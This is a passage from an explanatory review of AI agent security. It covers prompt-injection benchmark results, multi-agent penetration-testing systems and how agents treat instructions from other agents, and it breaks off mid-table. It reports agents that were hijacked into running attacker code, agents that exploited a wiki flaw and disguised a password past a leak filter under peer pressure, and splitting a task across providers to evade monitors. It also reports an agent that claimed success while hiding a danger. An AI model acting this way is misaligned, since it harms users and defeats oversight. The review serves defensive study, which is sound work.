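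Sol's result was 20.0% in one report and 27.0% in the other, so the attacks or the settings must have differed. That makes it unreliable to compare companies across reports, and Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% don't show which model is safer. Within Anthropic's own comparison, Opus 5 did clearly better than every model from another company, the best of which was Meta's Muse Spark at 16.5%.

The tests also stop at fifteen attempts, which is a small number. The success rate against Opus 5 rose from 0.2% after one attempt to 2.0% after fifteen. In an older Gray Swan test, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the success rate against Opus 4.5 rose from 33.6% after ten attempts to 63% after 100. Opus 5 starts from a much lower rate, but the 15-attempt figure doesn't show where it would level off. And because the set is fixed, it can't measure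 how well an attacker would do by studying Opus 5 and writing something new, the problem Nasr and colleagues identified.

Anthropic's browser test uses an adaptive attacker. In 129 scenarios, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded when Auto Mode was on, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Auto Mode scans incoming data and blocks dangerous actions. Without it, the attack success rate was 3.7%. Sonnet 5, a smaller model, did better in the browser, at 0.93%, but worse than Opus 5 on Gray Swan's set, so one test isn't enough to rank two models, even from the same developer.

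The headline's "may have solved" overstates the evidence. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of what an agent meets in use, zero successes would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. They aren't a random sample, and Anthropic ran the test on its own product. Some outside results also count against such claims. The security company PromptArmor reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider in its *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks, though PromptArmor sells protection and so has an incentive to find weaknesses.

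### Does the loop favour the defender?

OpenAI argued in the Atlas post that it could stay ahead of attackers because it can see inside its models, knows its own defences and has more computing power. It can also change the agent, which an attacker can't do.

Access to an agent's tool calls and reasoning traces is useful, but outsiders may manage without it. OpenAI tested GPT-Red on an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a simulated copy, where it could observe the tool calls. It then attacked the live agent and achieved all three of its goals, which included cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order. An attacker who can build a good enough copy could practise the same way, though few would have an orchestrator as strong as GPT-Red. Reasoning traces may also become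 less informative, since OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra has more control than its predecessor over what it writes in its reasoning.

Defenders have a clearer advantage in computing power. Wallace (2026), in *GPT-Red*, calls OpenAI's project the largest safety training run ever documented. With that much computing power, OpenAI's attacker succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. In the 2025 competition, people had beaten the search, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of tries each side had. An attacker doesn't need to match the defender's budget, however, because the attacker can stop after finding one serious weakness, while the defender has to look for all of them. Yuan and colleagues spent at most $1,000 on the search that produced their best attacking system, and it worked on commercial chat models it had not queried before.

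Patching is probably the defender's best advantage. A single update protects every user and can make all of an attacker's working injections useless. Attackers also reveal their methods when they use them, and OpenAI can then use those methods in training. But patches take time. When OpenAI published the vending machine test, new safeguards for the machine were still being tested.

The usual reply is that the attacker needs only one success. In one challenge of the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, a defence cut the share of successful submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1% to 0.4%. That is excellent when judged by single attempts, but people still beat every challenge in the study. VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, where attackers had got through by the 200th attempt in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with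 them.

How much one success is worth depends on what the attacker wants. If an attacker sends the same injection to 1,000 people whose agents each have a 0.2% chance of following it, two agents will follow it on average. That is enough for a thief who doesn't care whose account he empties. Lowering the rate from 0.5% to 0.2% is well worth doing because it spares three of the five people who would otherwise have been robbed, but it doesn't stop the thief. An attacker who wants one particular executive's mailbox has a harder time, because repeated attempts on the same target are easier to notice and a patch may arrive before any of them works.

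The loop can make attacks rarer and harder to carry out, and the 2026 figures are decent evidence that it does, but it can't guarantee that the next attack will fail. OpenAI itself doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says prompt injection may never be ‘solved’ for browser agents* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to limit the damage an attack can do. In *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025), Aikido Security researcher Charlie Eriksen says that red teaming catches obvious failures, but that the underlying problem will remain until there are clearer limits on what agents may do and whose instructions they should follow.

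Some designs build in such limits by having the agent fix its plan before it reads any untrusted content, so an injected instruction can't add a step. Nasr and colleagues left these designs out of their tests because the attacks could not have succeeded in most of the chosen scenarios. The drawback is that the agent can't handle tasks where the next step depends on what it reads, such as following the instructions in a colleague's email.

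## Orchestrators that direct worker agents in penetration tests

When an orchestrator directs worker agents in a penetration test, the target is ordinary software or a network, and the main difficulty is organising a long job. The job is long because a tester has to find a likely vulnerability, exploit it to show that it is real, check the outcome and write it up. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what a system's owner never meant to allow.

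### The division of labour in Co-RedTeam

*Co-RedTeam* (He, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Google and Michigan State University that looks for vulnerabilities in a program's source code and tries to prove them by running the program. All its agents use the same language model but differ in their instructions, their tools and what they read.

| Role | What it works from | What it passes on |
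|---|---|---|
| Analysis | Source code, public catalogues of common flaws, notes from earlier jobs | Suspected vulnerabilities, each with file, line and an account of how outside input could reach the flaw |
| Critique | The list of suspicions, and the code if needed | A risk level, a verdict (approve, reject or refine) and reasons |
| Planner | A vulnerability and the results so far | A written plan and the next command |
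| Validation | The proposed command | Approval, or a request for correction |
| Execution | An approved command | Output and error messages from an isolated environment |
| Evaluation | The output | Whether the step worked, what went wrong and what to try next |

The analysis and critique agents get three rounds to refine the list. The other four agents then work in a loop for up to 20 rounds, stopping early if they demonstrate the vulnerability or further progress looks unlikely. If the user supplies a description of a known vulnerability, the system can skip to this loop.

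He and colleagues use the name "orchestrator" only for another component, which starts the agents, gives each its tools, checks that the source code exists and decides when to stop. Ordinary orchestration code can do much of this. The planner is more like the orchestrator in the email test because it decides what to try next.

### Why the agents write things down

A long test produces more text than a model can use well. *STRIATUM-CTF* (2026) describes "context drift", in which an agent loses track of its early findings and repeats attempts that have already failed. According to *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026), the first evaluation of PentestGPT, an early assistant for human testers, had already found that models could handle single subtasks but struggled to keep track of the whole assessment.

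Co-RedTeam's planner keeps a written plan in which every step has a status, such as planned, done or blocked. After a failure, it marks the step as blocked, adds a correction and rewrites any later steps that relied on the same mistaken assumption. A separate evaluation agent condenses long output into a short assessment for the planner to work from.

The system also keeps notes between jobs on patterns that pointed to real flaws, strategies that worked or failed, and commands worth reusing. An agent that searches the notes gets the three most relevant entries.

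IronCurtain, an open-source framework by the security specialist Niels Provos, relies even more on the written record. In an August 2026 article for APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, Provos explains that its orchestrator chooses the next agent by reading a journal that agents can add to but not delete from. The orchestrator never reads the code under examination. Every agent starts with an empty context and picks up the state of the investigation from the journal and other saved files. A person can read the journal afterwards to see why the investigation went as it did.

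### Co-RedTeam against simpler set-ups

He and colleagues tested Co-RedTeam on three collections of tasks. Cybench consists of security puzzles from competitions. BountyBench uses flaws in real software, with separate tasks for exploiting a flaw and for detecting one without a description. CyberGym tasks require a working demonstration of a known flaw. The table compares Co-RedTeam with the model on its own and with C-Agent, a simpler agent that runs commands and reads the results.

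| Set-up | Model | Cybench | BountyBench, exploit | BountyBench, detect | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | Gemini 3 Pro | 18.5% | 17.5% | 0% | 12.1% |
| C-Agent | Gemini 3 Pro | 47.8% | 47.5% | 5.0% | 21.5% |
| Co-RedTeam | Gemini 3 Pro | 63.7% | 65.0% | 20.0% | 37.3% |
| Model alone | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.6% | 12.5% | 0% | 8.3% |
| C-Agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.8% | 40.0% | 2.5% | 15.8% |
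| Co-RedTeam | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 60.0% | 12.5% | 31.5% |
| Co-RedTeam, no memory | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0% | 40.0% | 7.5% | 22.6% |
| Co-RedTeam, no execution | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.5% | 12.5% | 0% | 14.3% |

Co-RedTeam did better than C-Agent with both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Co-RedTeam with the older Gemini 2.5 Pro also beat C-Agent with Gemini 3 Pro on all four measures. The two systems took about the same time to run, so longer running times don't explain the lead, but the models may still have processed different amounts of text.

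Running the program mattered most to Co-RedTeam's results. Without execution, it exploited 12.5% of the BountyBench flaws, the same share as the model alone, so planning and checking alone did not raise the success rate.

The memory makes the comparison less even because He and colleagues had stocked it beforehand with notes from security databases and human experts. Without it, Co-RedTeam fell to 40.0% on the BountyBench exploitation tasks, level with C-Agent and just below the 42.5% of OpenHands, a general coding agent. Its whole lead on those tasks depended on the memory, but it stayed well ahead without it on Cybench and CyberGym.

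The evidence for separate roles is mixed. Removing the validation agent lowered exploitation on BountyBench from 60.0% to 42.5%, but removing the critique agent lowered detection only from 12.5% to 10.0%. The BountyBench scores move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests 40 tasks, so the measured benefit of the critique agent seems to be a difference of one task.

Detection is still Co-RedTeam's weak point. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, 14.3% of the vulnerabilities it reported matched the one it was supposed to find. If there were 40 tasks, that is about 5 matches in 35 reports. Some of the other 30 may have been real flaws that the benchmark doesn't list, but someone would have to check each one.

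### How much depends on the model and how much on the program

Co-RedTeam's results come from its own designers, who also chose the simpler systems to compare it against. In *Determinants and Limits of LLM Security-Tool Orchestration*, Gerard, Zeghaider and Guo (2026) used HexStrike-AI, an open-source program that gives a model access to more than 150 security tools, and varied the client, which passes messages between the model and those tools. With the same DeepSeek model, one client did 2.1 times as well as another.

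The study covered 86 competition puzzles under nine combinations of model, client and tool access, for 774 trials. After the first round, Gerard and colleagues repaired faulty tools, changed how the agents behaved and added eleven tools. The share of solved trials rose from 55.4% to 72.0%. They reran only the failed trials, so the total couldn't fall, and some of those trials might have succeeded on a second try without any repairs. A separate check suggests that chance played a fairly small part, since 17 of 20 cases gave the same verdict every time over 60 runs. A more serious problem, which they acknowledge, is that they tuned the repairs on the same puzzles they used to measure the improvement. They also caution that they showed the client's effect for only one model.

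Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*, compared 19 models using the same simple agent program with three standard security tools. They tested each model on 300 servers. Every server ran one service with a known flaw and either one or three services with no known flaws. The agent received the server's address and had about 40 minutes or 40 steps to gain the ability to run commands on it.

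Success rates on the 150 servers with one extra service ranged from 12.0% for Qwen2.5-72B to 69.3% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Adding more services made little difference, and Gemini succeeded on 68.7% of the servers with three extra services. Models that scored higher on a general test tended to break into more servers (correlation of 0.886).

The 69.3% is the share of servers, 104 of 150, that the model broke into in at least one of three attempts. The success rate per attempt could be anywhere from 23%, if it broke into each of those servers only once, to 69.3%, if it succeeded every time. The servers were built around only 30 different flaws, with five servers for each. A model that can exploit a flaw on one server will probably manage it on the other four, so the effective sample is smaller than 150. All the flaws were publicly known, and one of the tools came with ready-made attacks for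 many of them. The result is good evidence that a model can find a known weakness on a single machine, but it doesn't measure whether the model can discover a new one or what a team of worker agents would add.

Swapping the model changed the success rate nearly sixfold, while swapping the client changed it about twofold. These ratios depend on which models and clients Luo and colleagues compared, so they don't show that the model is three times as important. The models were released between June 2024 and December 2025, a period of fast progress. The twofold gap is between just two clients, and a worse client could have made it arbitrarily large.

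The two studies also seem to disagree about why agents fail. Luo and colleagues attribute 46% of failures to inadequate tools and 42% to models that used the tools badly. Gerard and colleagues found that the failures left after their repairs came from reasoning or the test environment, not from missing tools. The number of tools probably explains most of the difference, since an agent with three tools will reach their limits sooner than one with more than 150. Luo and colleagues conclude that tools and their use hold back the best models more than reasoning does. But their tool problems include what many people would call reasoning errors, such as searching too narrowly for a ready-made attack, or choosing the wrong one for the right service and continuing to adjust its settings.

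### One target, 400 runs

Three attempts per server give only a rough idea of how much an agent's results vary. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026) ran each of four models 100 times against the same practice server, which had three deliberately weak services, with the same instructions and orchestration code. A run counted as a full success if the agent broke into all three services within 25 steps.

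| Model | Temperature | Full successes in 100 runs | Main way of falling short | Different sequences of phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.3 | 85 | Stopped before breaking into anything (8) | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.0 | 61 | An outage at the provider cut the run short (39) | 28 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.3 | 56 | Ran out of steps (23) | 98 |
| Qwen2.5-coder 14B | 0.3 | 25 | Declared the job finished too early (52) | 69 |

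The models are small or old, so their success rates matter less than how much the results varied between runs. Qwen found the flaw in the web shop's database in only 44 of its runs. A tester who ran it once would probably have missed the flaw, and three independent runs would all miss it about 18% of the time. A clean report from one run is therefore weak evidence that a system is secure.

Claude's 61% success rate mostly reflects the outage, since all 61 runs that weren't interrupted were full successes. An earlier draft of the paper classified the interruptions as refusals by the model and reported a refusal rate of 42%. Erdem found the mistake by rechecking the complete logs.

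Claude's variability can't be compared with that of the other models because it ran at a different temperature. Erdem meant to run all four models at 0.3, but the code sent no temperature setting to Anthropic, so Claude ran at the default of 1.0. That should have made its runs more varied, yet Claude had the fewest different sequences. The outage may be responsible, since runs that stop after about three steps tend to look alike. The counts for the other three models also need careful interpretation, because two runs count as different if a single phase is repeated or moved. GPT-4o-mini's runs averaged 24 steps, which left plenty of room for such small differences.

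Qwen, which could read its entire history, tried a password it had found on one service against another in 57% of runs. Claude and Gemini, which saw only about the last five exchanges, never did so. A long history wasn't necessary for reusing passwords, since GPT-4o-mini had the same short history as Claude and Gemini and still did so in 49% of runs. The order of attack may explain more of the difference, since Qwen and GPT-4o-mini usually began with the service that held the password file, whereas Claude and Gemini began with the web services. Erdem agrees that the experiment can't settle whether a longer history helps.

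### Who writes the plan

After breaking into one machine on a company's network, an attacker often uses it to reach others, which is called lateral movement. In *Autonomous Adversary*, Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026) tested lateral movement for the Canadian AI Safety Institute on an isolated copy of an office network. An orchestrator chose the actions, a worker agent carried them out, and a judge model checked each task against a stated condition.

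In one mode, a human expert wrote the plan, with a check for every task. In another, the orchestrator wrote its own plan and checks. In the fully autonomous mode, it also had to map the network for itself. These are the results for the simpler of two routes through the network:

| Model | Expert's plan | Own plan | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 tasks | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
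| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 19 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| GPT-5.1 | 9 of 9 | 6 of 13 | 2 of 10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 3 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 4 of 11 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 1 of 9 | 2 of 10 | No result |

Every entry is the best of several runs, so typical results were presumably worse. Sonnet finished in 17 minutes with the expert's plan. When it worked autonomously, it took 199 minutes and used nearly ten times as much text. On the longer route, no model finished even with the expert's plan, and the best model completed six of the ten tasks.

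The fractions in the last two columns can't be compared with each other or with those in the first column, because each orchestrator wrote its own list of tasks and could make them easy or hard. Sonnet's autonomous run passed 16 of 20 tasks but never reached the protected file that was the goal. Opus failed to obtain an administrator's password, which should have been an essential task in its plan, but reached the file by another route.

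Besides organising the work, the expert's plan told the orchestrator which route would succeed. *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (2026) separates these two kinds of help in tests on 70 vulnerable web applications. Agents with accurate information about a flaw could exploit it in up to 90% of cases, but when they had to look for flaws themselves, they generally found only about half. Much of the expert's contribution may therefore be knowing where to look.

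Some failures came from the written journal. In several runs, the orchestrator carried on as if it had a password, even though the judge had marked the search for one as failed. Mamun and colleagues recommend that an agent move on only when it has concrete evidence that the previous step worked, because otherwise the journal can preserve a false assumption.

The gap between single steps and complete attacks appears throughout the field. *Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web* (David and Gervais, 2025) reports that its system solved 76.9% of 104 website challenges. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) finds success rates below 10% on tests that cover a network of several machines. The survey's average of the best published results fell from 30% in 2023 to under 15% in 2025 and 2026, probably because the tests became harder, since the 2023 figure comes from a single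 collection of puzzles. Luo and colleagues found that stronger general models did better, so current models would probably beat many of these figures.

### Can a good workflow replace a stronger model?

Provos argues that finding new vulnerabilities depends on the workflow as well as on the most advanced models. Anthropic had presented a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system as a leading discovery by Mythos Preview, a model with restricted access. Provos, who had added the faulty code in 1998, ran an early version of his IronCurtain workflow on that code. The workflow identified the flaw using Sonnet 4.6, a model anyone could buy access to.

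That search was much easier than the original because Provos already knew where the flaw was. The workflow also failed to demonstrate the flaw. Provos then steered a stronger model, Opus 4.6, by hand until it produced a working demonstration, and used the experience to improve the workflow.

Provos later reported previously unknown vulnerabilities and other serious bugs in four widely used open-source projects. In one of them, the workflow ran on GLM 5.1, an open-weight model, and found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for eighteen years. He is withholding the names and details until the maintainers have dealt with the flaws, so outsiders can't yet check the findings. An investigation cost about $30 with Sonnet and $150 with Opus, not including his own time. He doesn't say how many investigations found nothing.

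Other studies support part of the argument. The client made a large difference in the HexStrike-AI tests, and Co-RedTeam with an older Gemini model beat a simpler agent with a newer one. But the model still mattered. Switching Co-RedTeam from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3 Pro raised its success rate on Cybench from 31.8% to 63.7%. In the lateral-movement study, Gemini 3 Pro Preview didn't get past the third of nine tasks even with an expert's plan. DeepSeek did worse, partly because of errors at its provider.

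A smaller version of Qwen 3.5 that Provos tried was too weak to run IronCurtain's workflow at all, and GLM 5.1 ran on its developer's hardware throughout. *Big Enough to Break Out* reports that openly available models on ordinary graphics processors are enough for the penetration-testing agents it measured, but carrying out a penetration test is a different task from finding an unknown flaw in well-examined code.

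Provos did not compare his workflow with a plain coding agent, so his results are weak evidence about how much the workflow contributed. A fair test would run GLM 5.1 both ways on the same code with the same budget, repeat each version several times, and count the confirmed flaws. His results are still decent evidence that commercially available models can find new vulnerabilities with some expert help.

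### What a human tester still adds

In Provos's account, the improved workflow ran the investigations without manual steering, but the decisions before and after them still required an expert's years of experience. He chose the targets, noticed that a test machine had too little memory for one of the flaws to appear, and carried out a guided analysis with another model to judge how serious the GLM finding was.

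A tool designed around a human tester's judgment can perform much worse without it. *APT-Agent* (2026) compares a new automated system with PentestGPT in ten runs on each of seven services. The new system succeeded in 84.29% of runs and PentestGPT in 18.57%. PentestGPT was built to advise a person, but the person in this test could do little more than copy and paste, so the result is weak evidence of what a skilled tester could do with it.

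A person also has to decide which findings are worth the client's attention. Provos would have the workflow demonstrate every flaw before anyone reports it, so that the client doesn't have to investigate false alarms. This works well on a copy of the software, but on a live system the demonstration may take a service offline, such as a hospital's booking system.

Most of the scores above don't measure this risk. Ho's *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing* proposes a pilot benchmark that scores an agent on whether it keeps the system available and manages operational risk, as well as on what it finds. One of its two scenarios is a simulated water-treatment plant, where a conventional test would give full marks to an agent that found every flaw but stopped the pumps.

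In a summary of a Manning book chapter, people set the objectives, approve any escalation, enforce the scope, and remain responsible for the legal and ethical limits. An orchestrator can help with the first three by checking with a person before it acts, but that person needs to understand the request. This may take as much skill as doing the test by hand if the system can issue commands for hours or the target contains text planted to mislead the agents.

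## When an agent takes instructions from another agent

A worker agent in a penetration test may have no contact with the person who ordered the test. It receives a line from the orchestrator, such as a request to list the services running on a certain machine, and has to carry it out or turn it down. It hasn't seen the contract and doesn't know what the other workers have found. To decide well, it needs answers to four questions:

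1. Who sent the instruction?
2. What may the sender ask for?
3. Where did the request originate?
4. What is the work for?

Ordinary software can verify who sent a message. The orchestrator attaches a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and the worker's software checks it. A valid signature shows that the message came from someone with the orchestrator's key and that nobody changed it on the way.

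The signature doesn't establish the sender's authority, the origin of the request or its purpose. A genuine orchestrator may ask for more than the user allowed, pass on an instruction it picked up from a web page, or make requests it is entitled to make but use the combined results for something the workers would have refused to help with.

### Splitting a task hides its purpose

Suppose someone wants to steal a company's customer records and has an orchestrator divide the job among four workers. The first lists the machines on a network, the second finds which one holds the database, the third writes a script that copies a table to a file, and the fourth uploads a file to a storage account. A company moving its own records to a new supplier needs the same four tasks done. The two jobs differ in who owns the records and who controls the storage account, and none of the four instructions has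 to mention either.

A worker that refused every such fragment would be useless. Suppose 10 of 10,000 requests like these are part of a theft, and a worker refuses 80% of those and 5% of the harmless ones. It will refuse 8 requests that are part of a theft and about 500 that are harmless. Including the purpose with the task helps an honest orchestrator, but a dishonest one can make up a purpose.

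A check works better when it covers the whole job, as when a monitor reads every worker's tool calls. An attacker can avoid such a monitor by using models from several companies, since each company then sees only its own share of the work. The hackers behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 used a multi-agent system to get past Claude's safeguards, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*.

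### How a system loses track of where a request came from

An instruction can seem to come from a different source after one agent passes it to another. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025), Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov tested this with three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, and four models from 2024. The user made an ordinary request, such as asking for the contents of a web page. The page contained text written to look like an error report, which the worker agent read and passed on to the orchestrator. When the attack succeeded, the orchestrator mistook the text for a trustworthy status report and had the attacker's code run on the user's machine, which gave the attacker remote control.

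Computer security researchers call this failure the confused deputy problem, a term from a 1988 article by Norm Hardy. The deputy is a program with more authority than the attacker, who tricks it into using that authority for them. In these tests, each message between agents came from a genuine member of the system, so checking signatures would not have helped.

The effect is clearest for GPT-4o. When the user directly asked for the dangerous code, GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never ran it. In the hijacked systems, it ran the code in 58% to 90% of attempts, depending on the set-up. The contrast is weaker for the two Gemini models, which ran the code in about 40% of direct requests.

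Triedman and colleagues report average success rates of 45% to 64% across models for the five set-ups. These averages can't all be right, because in one AutoGen set-up every model's rate is at least 60% but the stated average is 58%. The rates for single models, each based on about 60 runs, are a better guide.

The researchers also tried three prompt injection texts from earlier work, which almost never succeeded. They conclude that hijacking the coordination between agents is a new kind of attack, but the comparison shows only that this attack succeeded more often than three fixed texts. Nasr and colleagues later found that fixed texts are a poor test of what injections can do.

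A worker agent's refusal protects the user only if the reason reaches whoever assigns the work next. In some runs, a coding agent declined to write malicious code, but the agent that reads files wrote some itself, with a comment warning against running it, and another agent ran it. In other runs, a coding agent recognised the danger and wrote a warning into the code, but reported success to the orchestrator without mentioning the problem. The orchestrator then told it to run the code.

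### Do models obey a peer where they refuse a user?

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested whether 18 models would install malware when the instruction came from the user, from a document the agent looked up, or from another agent that had read such a document. They wrote six versions of the instruction and ran each up to three times for every combination of model and source. They counted a model as vulnerable if at least one run succeeded.

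By that rule, all 18 models were vulnerable to a peer agent, which suggests that models trust other agents completely. The results for each version of the instruction, listed in the paper's appendix, look less dramatic. With 18 models and six versions, there are 108 combinations for each route:

| Source of the instruction | Models that ran the malware at least once | Combinations that worked |
|---|---|---|
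| User | 17 of 18 (94.4%) | 80 of 108 (74%) |
| Document | 15 of 18 (83.3%) | 63 of 108 (58%) |
| Peer agent | 18 of 18 (100%) | 88 of 108 (81%) |

Instructions from a peer agent still succeeded most often, but only by about seven points over those from the user. Six models ran the malware for more versions of the instruction when it came from a peer, five for fewer, and seven for the same number. Some of the more cautious models were among those that ran it more often for a peer. Claude 4 Sonnet ran it for one of the six versions when the instruction came from a user and four when it came from a peer, and Llama 4 went from none to four.

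The experiment can't show that these models complied because the sender was an agent. The user's message contained the command and text meant to pressure the model into running it. The calling agent usually passed on only the command, so the second agent saw fewer signs of an attack. The second agent's system prompt also differed, telling it that other agents would call on it for specific operations. A cleaner test would send the same words under the same system prompt and change only the sender's label.

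Lupinacci and colleagues suggest that safety training has mostly covered conversations with people. That is plausible for the models they tested, which date from November 2024 to July 2025. Five models recognised the user's instruction as malicious and ran it anyway. The researchers attribute this partly to the model treating access to a tool as permission to use it.

### Agents that push each other

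One agent can lead another into breaking a rule without an attacker being involved. *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, published by the security company Irregular in March 2026, describes a simulated business called MegaCorp, where agents did routine office work. A user asked for the name of the next chief executive, which was in a restricted report on the internal wiki. A lead agent gave the job to an analyst agent, whose account couldn't open the report. The analyst said so and apologised.

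The lead agent didn't accept that. Over several messages, it claimed that the board was furious and ordered the analyst to use any vulnerability it could find. The analyst studied the wiki's source code, found a security flaw and used it to pose as an administrator. It then opened the report and passed on the answer.

In this case, the sender was genuine, the request started with a real user, and the purpose was harmless enough. The only problem was that the user's request, however urgent, didn't give the lead agent the authority to have anyone break into the wiki.

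Much of the pressure came from the lead agent's instructions. According to Irregular, they described the agent as a strong manager, included the line "Do not take no for an answer!" and directed it to have its analysts find creative ways around obstacles. The instructions didn't mention hacking, and developers do use such encouragement to stop agents from giving up too early. But this encouragement was strongly worded, so a fair test of how much the exchange between the agents contributed would need to repeat the task with milder instructions.

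In another scenario, one agent wrote social media posts and a second reviewed them. A malicious user asked for a post containing login details from a technical document. The reviewer refused at first, but gave in when the writer replied that management had approved the post and that failure would cost the company money. After the company's leak filter blocked the post, the agents disguised the password so that the filter missed it. Irregular says the behaviour in its scenarios arose without adversarial prompting, which fits the wiki case better than this one, where the user asked for the login details.

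Such behaviour occurred in "a meaningful fraction of runs", according to the summary, so the experiment shows that agents can push each other this far, but not how often a company should expect it. Agents can also influence each other in this way without giving orders. The Cooperative AI Foundation reports that during an attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, one agent justified continuing by pointing to what its peers were doing.

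### What a label does to an orchestrator's trust

Orchestrators face the reverse problem of deciding which workers to believe. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) introduces TrustFork, a benchmark that tests whether orchestrators rely on evidence or on the name a worker displays. Each task gives an orchestrator four workers. Three serve the user, and the fourth has a private goal that leads it to ignore a risk, follow an attacker's plan or try to gain authority. The orchestrator can't change any files itself, so harm occurs only if it lets a worker act.

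Each of the 30 risk scenarios, such as a clean-up tool that deletes too much, has 63 versions. Some hide the workers' identities, some show them truthfully and some swap them. The researchers tested eight orchestrator models from 2025 and 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, each under up to three harnesses, for a total of 16 systems. Of 30,240 runs, 27,826 were valid.

Orchestrators tended to favour workers from their own model family. The table shows what happened to the dangerous worker when the displayed family was true and when it was reversed, for the eight systems that used the OpenCode harness:

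| Share of tasks in which… | True family label | Reversed family label |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator obtained the risky response | 25.9% | 74.6% |
| The dangerous worker received part of the work | 62.3% | 77.7% |
| Its response became the main one | 23.8% | 31.7% |
| Its response governed what was done | 18.1% | 25.3% |

Mao and colleagues emphasise the near tripling in the first row. The last row matters more for safety, and the difference there is about seven points.

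Even that may not be due to the label alone. Each scenario has 63 versions, one for each combination of seven ways of displaying identity, three dangerous goals and three rules about how many workers to consult. The 63 versions therefore can't also include every pairing of labels with groups of workers. In the paper's examples, the models behind the labels change together with the labels, and in two of the three, the dangerous worker also moves to a different position in the list. To isolate the effect of the label, the models and the dangerous worker's position would both have to stay fixed.

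In the paper's headline result, orchestrators still acted on the dangerous worker's response in 72.0% of cases where another worker had contradicted it. This is an unweighted average over the 16 systems, which ranged from 48.0% to 100%, and it excludes runs in which nobody contradicted the dangerous worker. When orchestrators could choose how many workers to consult, 73.2% of tasks produced no evidence contradicting any response. The researchers count 760 runs in which the dangerous worker kept its authority after a contradiction, less than 3% of the total.

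Consulting all four workers cut the share of tasks in which the orchestrator adopted unsafe advice from 63.8% to 33.5%, but the share in which the risk spread further fell by only five percentage points. The timing of corrections made a larger difference. When a correction led the orchestrator to change its decision before the first action, the risk spread in 13.4% of tasks, compared with 56.5% when the change came afterwards. Once a dangerous action was complete, the system repaired the damage in only 3.9% of cases.

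A language model graded the runs. Its grades agreed well but not perfectly with those of experts on 96 of them (kappa of 0.72 for both the headline measure and harm).

### The developers' written rules

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for how their models should treat instructions from different sources, and both revise them. The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec bases a message's authority on its position in the conversation. OpenAI's own rules come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Tool results, quoted text and attached files have no authority by default. The model should treat instructions in them as information, unless someone with authority has told it to follow them.

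Under the Model Spec, an orchestrator that sends messages to a worker in the user role has a user's authority, whether or not a person is directing it. The worker's report has no authority when it comes back as a tool result. For longer tasks, the Model Spec adds an agreed scope that sets out which goals the model may pursue, which side effects it may cause and when it must ask for approval. The scope must also include a time limit or another condition that ends it.

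Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, Claude gives the most trust to Anthropic, then to operators (the businesses that build on Claude), then to users. An operator or user can be another AI, because the role depends on what a participant does in the conversation, not on whether it is a human or an AI. Claude treats instructions from any agent outside those roles as information, not as orders it has to follow.

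Under the constitution, if an agent without the authority to approve something passes on an approval, Claude should treat it as a report that someone approved, and check it against other information if much depends on it. Authority to approve can't grow as it passes down a chain of agents. Claude should also be wary of appeals to urgency or special authority. The reviewer at MegaCorp needed these rules because the writer had no power to approve the post and only claimed that management had approved it.

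The Model Spec's ranking is easier for a developer to build into software, because code can read each message's position. But it depends on each message being in the right position. If the orchestration code copies a web page into the user's position without marking it as quoted text, the model may give the page a user's authority. The constitution relies more on Claude's judgement, which can handle cases that no ranking covers but can also fail under pressure. Both documents describe how a model should behave and don't prove that it behaves that way. The experiments by Triedman and Lupinacci can't test either version, because all the models they used came out before both were published.

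### Authority as an overlap

Both sets of rules point towards a principle that security engineers have long applied to ordinary programs. A worker may do only what the user has allowed, the orchestrator may assign and the task requires. If *U*, *O* and *T* are the sets of actions that meet each condition, the permitted actions are

*P* = *U* ∩ *O* ∩ *T*

where ∩ means the overlap of the sets. If the worker hands part of its job to another agent, that agent's permissions must lie within *P*. Authority can shrink at each handover or stay the same, but it can't grow.

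Suppose a user authorises a penetration test of a company's booking server and nothing else. The orchestrator's network account can also reach the company's payments server. While testing the booking server, a worker finds the payments server's name in a settings file. The orchestrator then instructs another worker to scan the payments server for the same flaw.

| Request to the worker | Has the user allowed it? | May the orchestrator assign it? | Does the task require it? | Permitted? |
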